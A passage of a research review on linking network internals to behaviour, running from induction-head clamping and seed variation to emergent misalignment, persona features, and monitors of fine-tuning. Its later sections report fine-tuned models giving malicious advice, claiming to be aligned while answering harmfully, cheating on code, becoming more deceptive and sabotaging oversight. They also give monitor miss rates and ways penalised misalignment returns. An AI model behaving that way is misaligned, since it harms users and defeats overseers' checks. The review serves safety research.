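A penalty acts on every part of the network that affects the penalised quantity. Grammatically related words are often adjacent, so a penalty on syntactic attention also discourages attention to neighbouring words in general. That attention has uses besides grammar, such as completing fixed phrases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause might be a pattern closely associated with the one they measured. A useful control would be an equally strong penalty on attention between words that are just as close together but not grammatically related.

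The network may also lower the penalty without losing the structure. Because γ counts only the strongest head, one head with an attention weight of 0.8 incurs twice the penalty of two heads with 0.4 each. Some syntactic information could therefore survive if the network spread it over several heads, where the attachment score might not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for a similar effect in image classifiers by looking for selectivity in combinations of neurons.

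Removing a penalty can itself disturb training. Models did worst on every measure when the team removed the penalty, by setting λ to zero, during the transition at around step 6,000. Models recovered fully if the team removed it well before the transition, and suffered only limited damage if the team removed it afterwards. If researchers had tried only one removal time, and it fell during the transition, they could have blamed the loss of the structure for harm that came partly from removing the penalty.

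Changes of architecture, such as the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues used to hasten induction heads, carry the same risk.

### Clamping activations during training

A more targeted approach is to fix particular activations at chosen values while the rest of the network learns. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) calls this clamping and compares it with optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control specific neurons in a living brain.

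Researchers trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on short sequences of handwritten characters and labels. For example, if the sequence was character A, label 0, character B, label 1 and then A again, the correct answer was 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find the answer in the sequence itself. With five possible labels, random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time. The model first learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 percent accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

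Ablating single heads in the finished model was a poor test of what they did, because the other heads could compensate for the missing one. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head barely changed it. Yet the strongest head reached about 98 percent accuracy when it was the only active head in the second layer, and the other seven together did equally well.

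The team also trained new models with just one active head in the second layer. Whichever head they kept, the model learned to solve the task, but more slowly than with all eight. The extra heads were therefore not needed to solve the task, but they sped up learning, which ablating the finished model could not have shown.

### Why the circuit forms suddenly

In the two-head algorithm, a first-layer head passes information about each token to the next position, and the induction head does the matching and copying. Singh and colleagues asked whether one of these operations forms suddenly or the jump comes from their interaction.

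A simplified example with three numbers shows how interaction can produce a jump. Suppose a model learns a, b and c by reducing the loss ½(1 − abc)². Each step changes a at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. The numbers barely move at first, but each one speeds up the growth of the others as it grows, so the loss stays flat and then falls quickly. If b and c are held at 1, the rate for a starts at 0.9, and the loss falls smoothly from the beginning. So a component that learns smoothly when everything else is in place can seem to appear suddenly in an ordinary run.

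The team applied this reasoning to a network with one active induction head by supplying different operations in perfect form from the start of training.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a jump |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost unchanged |
| The whole first-layer operation | Matching and copying | A jump less than half as long |
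| The first-layer operation and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |
| Copying | The first-layer operation and matching | Short plateau, then a quick jump |
| The first-layer operation and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

They conclude that the jump comes mainly from the interaction of the first-layer operation, matching and copying. Researchers had previously explained it mainly by the first two, assuming that copying was easy.

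Changes to the data supported this division. With more kinds of character, the induction head formed later, and the clamped runs showed that the delay came from matching. With more labels, it also formed later, but copying was slower and matching was not. The delay alone would not have distinguished these cases. The team suggests that a larger vocabulary might similarly delay induction heads in a language model, but did not test this.

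### Clamping compared with checkpoint measures

Researchers can also give saved checkpoints from an ordinary run a perfect version of one operation. Singh and colleagues did this with matching and used the loss at each checkpoint to measure progress in copying. The loss still fell abruptly, although copying improved smoothly when the model had perfect matching throughout training.

The example with three numbers suggests why. In an ordinary run, copying is of little use until matching works, so training hardly improves it before then. The progress measure correctly records how well copying worked at each checkpoint, but the shape of its curve depends on the rest of the network. The ablations at successive checkpoints by Olsson and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues have the same limitation.

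Clamping has side effects of its own. The team first tried the simplest method, giving a new network the trained first layer of another. The new network learned much faster when the two had started from the same seed. The second layer must read information from particular directions in the residual stream, and those directions depend on the initial weights. With only one donor network, a researcher could have mistaken the effect of compatible weights for that of having a previous-token head.

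Fixing activations avoids that problem but can create others. When the team made every first-layer head attend to the previous token, the network learned much more slowly, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. Clamping the first-layer operation also made the task somewhat easier, since it separated information that the network would otherwise have had to separate itself.

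The biggest limitation of clamping is that researchers must know what a perfect version of the operation would do. That was possible here because the task was designed to have one kind of solution and a run took about seven minutes on a laptop. For most abilities of a large language model, nobody could specify the values to insert. The results explain how an induction head forms, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

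### Repeating the run

Repeating a training run with different seeds does not disturb the training process. If networks with more of some internal structure also show more of a behaviour, the two are linked by more than developing at the same time in training. This is still a correlation, and the comparison works only if the runs differ enough, as the 25 BERT models show.

Training new runs also tests whether a finding applies beyond one network. Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint. *PolyPythias* (2025) allows wider tests by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The runs also differ in the order of their training data. Training was largely stable across seeds in benchmark performance, internal representations and the development of the weights, with some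 exceptions.

This supports broad claims based on Pythia, such as roughly when in training performance improves, more than it supports claims about individual components. Overall stability does not imply that the same head does the same job in every run. Even small networks trained on group operations learned different families of matrices in different orders.

The exceptions matter more when a study has only one run. If one run in ten develops unusually, a researcher who trains a single model has a 10 percent chance of describing an unusual one, with no other runs to reveal the mistake. Ten runs would include at least one unusual one about 65 percent of the time. Even if a pattern holds in all ten runs, it could still fail in up to 26 percent of runs overall, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it holds in a single run, the same confidence level allows a failure rate of up to 95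 percent.

The number of runs a study needs depends on its claim. One run can be enough to show that a particular model uses a particular circuit, but many are needed to show that training tends to produce the circuit or that the circuit usually forms before a behaviour. A sensible approach is to develop the explanation on one seed and test it on others without changing the criteria.

### Predicting the rule a model has learned

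In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets in a task with two possible solutions. They used variation between the runs to make predictions.

One solution is to check that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other is to check that the brackets are properly nested, which also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Every training string passed both checks or failed both, so the models could reach perfect accuracy with either. To find out which rule each model had learned, the team tested the models on unfamiliar strings such as "())(()", which has three brackets of each kind but breaks the nesting rule at the third bracket.

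The models had one, two or three layers and varied in number of heads and strength of weight decay. For each combination, the team trained 15 models from five sets of initial weights and three data orders. All the models scored at least 99 percent on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones, where a model that follows the nesting rule scores 100 percent, 66 models scored zero and 28 scored at least 90 percent. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order often shifted the score by 10 points or more, and in extreme cases by over 90.

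No one-layer model learned to check nesting. Eighteen of these models judged unfamiliar strings by whether the first symbol was an opening bracket. None of them could have been using this rule on familiar strings. Saved checkpoints of other one-layer models showed signs of the same rule earlier in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage and suppressed only on familiar input. Weight decay may remove such remnants, and all 18 models were trained without it.

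To predict the rule from the model's internal workings, the team examined attention from the end of each string. A bracket counts as a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that point. Some heads consistently separated violations from other brackets by giving one group more attention than the other. Using only familiar data, the team called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 percent of the relevant strings.

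Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that did so, 68 percent had such a head. A hierarchical head was therefore a reliable sign that a model had learned nesting, but a model without one could still have learned it.

### How much the internals added

The number of layers and the strength of weight decay also affected which rule a model learned, so the heads might have provided no information beyond these settings. Li and colleagues tested this on held-out models using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

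| Basis for prediction | Held-out models with familiar settings | Held-out models with a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the settings were familiar, they predicted the rule better than the models' internals did. Internal evidence became useful for a new combination of layers and weight decay, where predictions from the settings were close to chance. General statistics, such as how much attention went to the end of the string, predicted the rule slightly better than the heads the team had chosen for their meaning. This is good evidence that internals can predict behaviour, but weaker evidence that the predictions depended on understanding a particular head.

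A second experiment isolated the effect of the seed. The team analysed 79 transformers that turned statements into questions, all with the same settings. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb starts its question with "Doesn't", while a model that moves the main clause's auxiliary starts with "Does". Both rules again fitted the training data.

Here the predictive sign was a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model produced the question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 percent followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85 percent of all the models that followed the rule had the head. By these figures, about two-thirds of all 79 models followed the rule, so having the head raised the odds only modestly. As a predictor, the head had an AUROC of 0.76.

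### When a predictor works against the behaviour

Li and colleagues then tested whether the bracket models used the attention patterns to apply the nesting rule. They made every head attend equally to all the tokens available to it, which removed the patterns and left the rest of the network intact.

The effect of ablation depended on the kind of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. In models with these heads, ablation made the models less likely to follow the nesting rule, as expected if the heads help to apply it. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other brackets. Models with these heads were also more likely than others to follow the nesting rule, but they followed it more closely after ablation, so the attention pattern had worked against the rule. The team found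 the same contrast when they ablated one head at a time or replaced each pattern with its average.

This can happen if the head usually develops alongside a stronger mechanism. Suppose the main mechanism adds 3 points in favour of the nesting rule and a sign-matching head subtracts 1. Models with both score 2, and models with neither score 0. The head therefore predicts a higher score, but removing it raises the score from 2 to 3. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of learning to check nesting or a useful mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They doubt the heads are a remnant of early training, because weight decay made them more common.

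Prediction and causation are less separate than they first seem. For the ablation result, the team classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, whereas the main predictions relied on familiar ones. A head can change type between the two, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When the team grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point on average. The team therefore presents the reversal as proof that such a case can exist, not as a general rule.

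The measured effect of ablation also depended on the test data. Spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Testing only on familiar strings could therefore have led researchers to dismiss a mechanism that mattered a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

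All these ablations used fully trained models, so they do not show whether a network needs hierarchical heads to learn nesting. To find out, researchers could penalise violation-tracking attention during training, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention, and count the seeds for which the network still learns the rule.

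## Fine-tuning: whether internal signals and misbehaviour move together

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model from scratch, let alone repeat the run with a mechanism suppressed. Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller dataset, is much cheaper. A run may last only tens or hundreds of steps, so researchers can save checkpoints every few steps and repeat the run with different data. Developers also fine-tune models before release, and an internal measure that detected harmful changes at that stage could save them a lot of behavioural testing.

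Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed, trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α is a scaling factor. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter contains 8,192. Fine-tuning changes only these adapters, so researchers can follow the change in the model's weights by tracking A and B alone.

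### Less toxic output from almost the same weights

The size of the change in a model's weights is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer language model, less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

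The team first looked for the source of toxic text in the original model. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Each vᵢ makes certain tokens more likely, and mᵢ, which depends on the input x, sets how strongly. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and selected the 128 vectors vᵢ closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities. The team then subtracted one direction at a time from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

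| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Original, minus the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Original, minus one toxic vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The team chose the strength of each subtraction so that the model's perplexity was about the same as after DPO.

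DPO more than halved toxicity, but the toxic vectors remained. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. The activation mᵢ of the toxic vectors fell because many small changes across the layers shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that trigger them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it. They undid the training by making the vectors easier to trigger.

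The change was visible in the activations of the toxic components but not in their weights. A follow-up paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), set the activations of toxic neurons in several pre-trained models to their values after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. The toxic neurons had changed in the expected direction, and Lee and colleagues had shown that subtracting these neurons' vectors reduces toxicity, but most of the improvement came from elsewhere in the network.

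### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make behaviour worse on tasks far outside the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. In one example, a model trained to give incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had a similar effect, as did fine-tuning a model that had never had safety training.

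Researchers usually ask a language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, then report the share of answers below a cut-off, often 30, as the misalignment rate. This rate depends on the cut-off, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that it also depends on the judge and the choice of questions. The kind of question can even determine whether a model appears misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some fine-tuned models produce harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

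Other behaviour changes before the harmful answers appear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps as they learned to write insecure code, and found that the models had, on average, acquired 93 percent of the coding skill before misalignment appeared. *Emergent Misalignment* examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint of fine-tuning. When the model trained on medical data, invented facts became common 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers did. When it trained on mathematical data, invented facts increased but malicious answers did not follow. An internal signal that rises before misaligned answers may therefore reflect the trained task or a tendency to invent facts rather than misalignment.

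### Persona vectors

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. Researchers write instructions that bring out the trait and instructions that suppress it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The vector is the difference between the average activations at a chosen layer during the two sets of remaining answers:

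v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

To measure a shift along this direction, researchers compare the average activation on a fixed set of prompts before and after fine-tuning:

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v / ‖v‖

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions and v is (3, 4), which has length 5. If fine-tuning changes the average activation by (1, 2), the shift is (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2. A change of (4, −3) is larger, but its shift is zero because it is at right angles to v. The measure therefore leaves out any change unrelated to the trait, as well as any relevant change that v fails to capture.

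These directions can exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from checkpoints of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, and found usable ones within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding them to the activations of the fully trained chat model still made it show the traits.

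These dates cannot establish whether a trait's representation comes before the corresponding behaviour, because the method needs coherent text that already expresses the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may exist before their procedure can find them. But they found that vectors could steer the model strongly even at checkpoints where instructions seldom brought out the trait. The strength of the direction and how readily the model shows the trait evidently develop at different rates.

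### OpenAI's persona features

A persona vector requires a trait chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues instead searched for the features that fine-tuning had changed, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that affected misalignment most without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

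The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that use role-play to try to make a model break its rules. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many characters in pretraining, some malicious. In their account, strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss because it makes bad advice more likely, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour.

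Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. A search of one million web documents for text related to these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

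The steering results are good evidence that the features can control misaligned behaviour, but they don't show that any one feature accounts for what fine-tuning did. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. Fine-tuning also made other features less active. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the largest drop in activation was in a feature that the team associates with the model's usual assistant character.

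*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on a malicious character. Models store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions of different features overlap. The paper argues that strengthening the feature for the trained task therefore also strengthens harmful features that point in similar directions. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5 percent, much more than removing random examples. The two explanations are compatible, since a malicious character could be one of these harmful features. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) expresses doubt that explanations based on manipulating internal representations will generalise beyond the datasets used to find them.

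### Whether the features gave early warning

In the original OpenAI experiments, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is less surprising given that the team had ranked features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. The team also fine-tuned separate models on 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad data. Clear misalignment required about 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code, but the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 percent, where the misalignment score was still zero.

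The internal measure was therefore more sensitive than the behavioural one to small amounts of bad data. This does not show that the feature rises earlier within a training run, because the comparison is between different finished models. A model trained on 5 percent bad data might never become misaligned, however long it trained.

A score of zero also doesn't rule out a change in behaviour, since a small test can easily miss rare answers. Another model in the study, which had learned to cheat on coding problems, scored zero on the main misalignment test even though its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Broader behavioural tests found that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the internal signal had detected a change that the main test missed.

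### Tracking traits at successive checkpoints

To find out whether internal signals or misbehaviour change first, researchers need to measure both at the same checkpoints. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, saved a checkpoint every ten steps while fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tracked shifts along seven directions extracted from each model beforehand, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

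For each model, they trained a statistical predictor on runs from four datasets to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven shifts, then applied it to runs from three other datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if its measured misalignment rate was above 6 percent. This predictor, used as a monitor, raised an alarm if the rate it predicted was above 6 percent. The table compares it with monitors that used different information.

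| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the adapter's update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The persona vector detected nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also raised many false alarms. The seven directions did better. A monitor with seven random directions missed 43.9 percent of the dangerous checkpoints, so the number of directions does not fully explain the improvement. The size of the weight update was almost useless for detecting them, which is consistent with what Lee and colleagues found about toxicity.

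Nghiem and colleagues also checked whether the monitor merely detected that fine-tuning had occurred. They trained each model on the same questions about extreme sports twice, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless ones. Misalignment rates were 7.4 to 26.4 percent after training on the dangerous answers and below 0.5 percent after training on the harmless ones. In Llama 3.1, the harmless training moved the activations 72 percent as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21 percent as high. The monitor's predictions therefore depended on the kind of change as well as its size.

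The monitor seldom gave early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. This is little evidence about whether the internal or the behavioural change came first, because the team had trained the monitor to predict the current misalignment rate and used the same 6 percent threshold for the alarm and for behaviour. A perfect monitor would therefore always raise the alarm at the same checkpoint. To test whether internal signals give advance warning, researchers could train a monitor to predict the misalignment rate 20 steps later and compare it with a prediction based on current behaviour alone.

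How well the internal signals match misbehaviour also depends on how the monitor is calibrated. When the team removed the advice and extreme-sports datasets from the calibration data, leaving few examples of misalignment, the monitor missed 68 percent of dangerous checkpoints. A version built from the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4 percent. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

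### A turn in the adapter's weights

A more contested claim is that the weights themselves show when a model becomes misaligned. In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter and reported that the model changed sharply from aligned to misaligned. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the signs of this transition included a spike in the gradient norm (the overall steepness of the loss) and an abrupt turn in the direction the adapter's weights were moving. If such a turn reliably marked the onset of misalignment, researchers could detect the onset without asking the model any questions.

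Rao and colleagues measured the turn in the same way. Let vₜ be the adapter's weights at step t, written as one vector. The measure is

c(t) = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The measure c compares the direction from the current weights to the weights five steps earlier with the direction from the current weights to the weights five steps later. If the weights move in a straight line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), the directions are opposite and c is −1. If they turn at (1, 0) and go to (1, 1), the directions are perpendicular and c is 0. If they return from (1, 0) to (0, 0), the directions are the same and c is 1.

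Noise can also raise c. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated movements are almost always nearly at right angles, so c rises from −1 towards 0 when steady progress becomes random movement. Rao and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out steps where the weights had moved very little.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about finance, each with a harmful and a safe answer. Every run had three phases of about 700 steps, which alternated between harmful and safe answers. Some runs started with harmful answers and others with safe ones. One version used a rank-1 adapter, as in the earlier work, and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the network. If a turn in the weights marks a change in alignment, it should appear whenever the model changes from aligned to misaligned, and perhaps when it changes back.

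In the first phase of bad advice, the rank-1 adapter's c spiked at step 200, but Rao and colleagues found no match between this spike and the misalignment rate. The spike did not recur in the later phases, where c rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. These swings grew larger from one phase to the next. Apart from spikes at the changes of phase, the gradient norm spiked only once, also at about step 200, and the team dismissed that spike as spurious.

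### The effect of answer length

About 40 examples of good advice were enough to realign a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned through another phase of training on bad advice. Wang and colleagues had also reported quick realignment. The misalignment score of their insecure-code model fell to 0.1 percent after 35 steps of training on secure code, and to 0.5 percent after 35 steps on correct health advice.

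Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the realigned model again, so its apparent resistance had depended on the data and was not a lasting effect of realignment. The abstract also states that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the results in the main text mostly concern the renewed misalignment. The experiment does not establish how length produced the effect. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, and the model may also have learned to associate long answers with good advice.

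This confound weakens conclusions about how easily misalignment can be reversed, but it cannot explain the mismatch between weights and behaviour in the first phase of bad advice, because the model had not yet trained on the good answers.

### How much the failed match shows

That first phase is also the only direct repetition of the earlier experiment, since the later phases start from an already trained adapter. A turn did appear there, so the dispute is about whether misaligned answers began at the same time, and there is little evidence on that point.

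Rao and colleagues saved the adapter every five steps but report testing behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, or once every 125 steps. The spacing may have varied, because they also give a result for step 5 of a phase. Tests 125 steps apart cannot show whether misalignment jumped at step 200 or well before it. The comparison also mixes two runs, since the spike comes from the rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates they cite beside it come from the rank-32 version.

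The behavioural score is coarse as well. GPT-4o mini judged 50 answers to each of eight questions, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The average alignment score could therefore have changed steadily without much effect on the share of answers counted as misaligned. The team also used one base model and mainly one dataset, and they do not report how much the results varied between seeds.

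The experiment is still good evidence against treating a turn in the adapter's weights as a general sign of misalignment, because in the later phases the measure rose and fell regardless of whether the advice was good or bad. But the experiment does not show that emergent misalignment lacks an internal signature. A turn in the weights can have many causes, whereas the directions that Nghiem and colleagues tracked have a known connection to particular traits. Their monitor also worked far better than one based on the size of the adapter's update.

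### Blocking features during training

None of these comparisons prevents the internal change from happening. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did so by penalising selected features during fine-tuning, much as Chen and colleagues had penalised syntactic attention in BERT. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and a sparse autoencoder for its 20th layer. Following a procedure similar to OpenAI's, they chose 20 features that could produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then added a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

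L = L_SFT + λ · average of [Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)²]

Here zₖ is the activation of feature k in the model being trained, and zₖ⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers features that fall. The penalty applies only to changes in the direction associated with misalignment. If a feature in the first group rises from 0.5 in the original model to 0.8 in the one being trained, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the bracket. If it instead drops to 0.3, it adds nothing.

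The model still had to learn to give bad financial advice, but without behaving badly on other subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning, 40 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, 21 percent were misaligned, and the model gave bad financial advice about as reliably as after ordinary fine-tuning. With λ at 100,000, only 2.8 percent were misaligned, but 12 percent were incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze all the layers after the 20th, misalignment fell to about 3 percent with almost no added incoherence.

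Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment for six other kinds of training data, such as health advice and insecure code. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93 percent across these domains, while performance on the trained task fell by about 4 percent. Penalising random features, or features chosen only for how much they had changed, reduced misalignment partly or not at all. The evaluation questions were different from those used to select the features. These results are strong evidence that, in a run of ordinary length, most of the misalignment depends on changes in a small group of features.

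That dependence did not last when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more epochs. Misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, later layers might have learned to produce misaligned answers without them, or earlier layers might have learned to produce the same effect through other directions in the 20th layer.

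Their evidence favours the last of these. Misalignment returned even with the later layers frozen, so changes to those layers were not necessary. When the team replaced the 20th layer's activations with those of the original model as it generated each token, misalignment disappeared. This locates the cause at or before that layer, but the replacement removes almost all the effects of fine-tuning on the earlier layers, so it does not identify particular features. The evidence against a change in meaning is weaker. The autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations accurately, but this could be true even if some features no longer stood for the same thing.

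A new search of the 20th layer found more features that could control misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment consistently lower over several epochs. A monitor that tracked only the original features could therefore have shown little change while the harmful answers returned.

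## What agreement between the two views establishes

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 features linked to misalignment, longer training brought the misbehaviour back through other directions in the network. If one behaviour can have several internal causes, agreement between internal and behavioural findings may be weaker evidence than it seems. In a simple enough network, researchers can calculate when its internals and outputs must change together and when one can change without the other.

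### A network with an exact solution

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a linear network with one hidden layer. The input x identifies an item, the hidden layer computes h = W₁x, and the output W₂h lists the item's predicted properties. In a small example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the properties include moving, flying and swimming.

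Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns. One pattern distinguishes animals from plants, and another distinguishes birds from fish. Each has a strength s, which is larger for the broad distinctions in this example because they account for more of the data.

Let c be the strength with which the first layer passes on a pattern, and d the corresponding strength for the second layer. The output then expresses the pattern with strength a = cd. Training changes the two layers at the rates

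τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where τ sets the time scale. Each layer learns faster when the other is stronger. If both start small and equal, they stay equal, and τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from a₀ to s. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 3 at about t = 1.33 and a pattern of strength 1 at about t = 3.45. The order in which the network learns the patterns depends only on their strengths in the data.

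A network without a hidden layer can reach the same final outputs, but it learns the two patterns together, reaching the halfway point of both at about t = 0.69. Learning curves could therefore distinguish the networks, even though tests after training could not.

Because c and d are equal, the hidden layer expresses each pattern with strength √a. The internal and behavioural curves therefore both depend on a, and neither can change without the other. Their onsets can still differ, but only because of the square root. If onset means half the final value, the hidden layer reaches it when a is only a quarter of s, at about t = 1.15 for the stronger pattern and 2.90 for the weaker one, so it seems to lead the output.

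The two curves can also have different shapes. In this model, the network comes to predict that salmon can fly, because it first learns what animals have in common and one of the two animals in the data flies. The pattern that separates birds from fish later cancels the error. Every pattern grows steadily throughout training, so an answer can appear and disappear without any mechanism doing the same.

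### When the hidden layer barely changes

The solution assumes slow learning, uncorrelated inputs and small initial weights roughly balanced between the layers. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) extends the exact solutions to more starting points, but still requires uncorrelated inputs and initial weights of a special form. It identifies the relative scale of the two layers as a key factor in how the network learns.

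The equations above imply that c² − d² stays constant during training. If c starts at 10, d starts at 0 and the pattern has strength 3, training ends with c at about 10.004 and d at about 0.3. The output goes from nothing to the complete pattern while the first layer changes by less than 0.05 percent.

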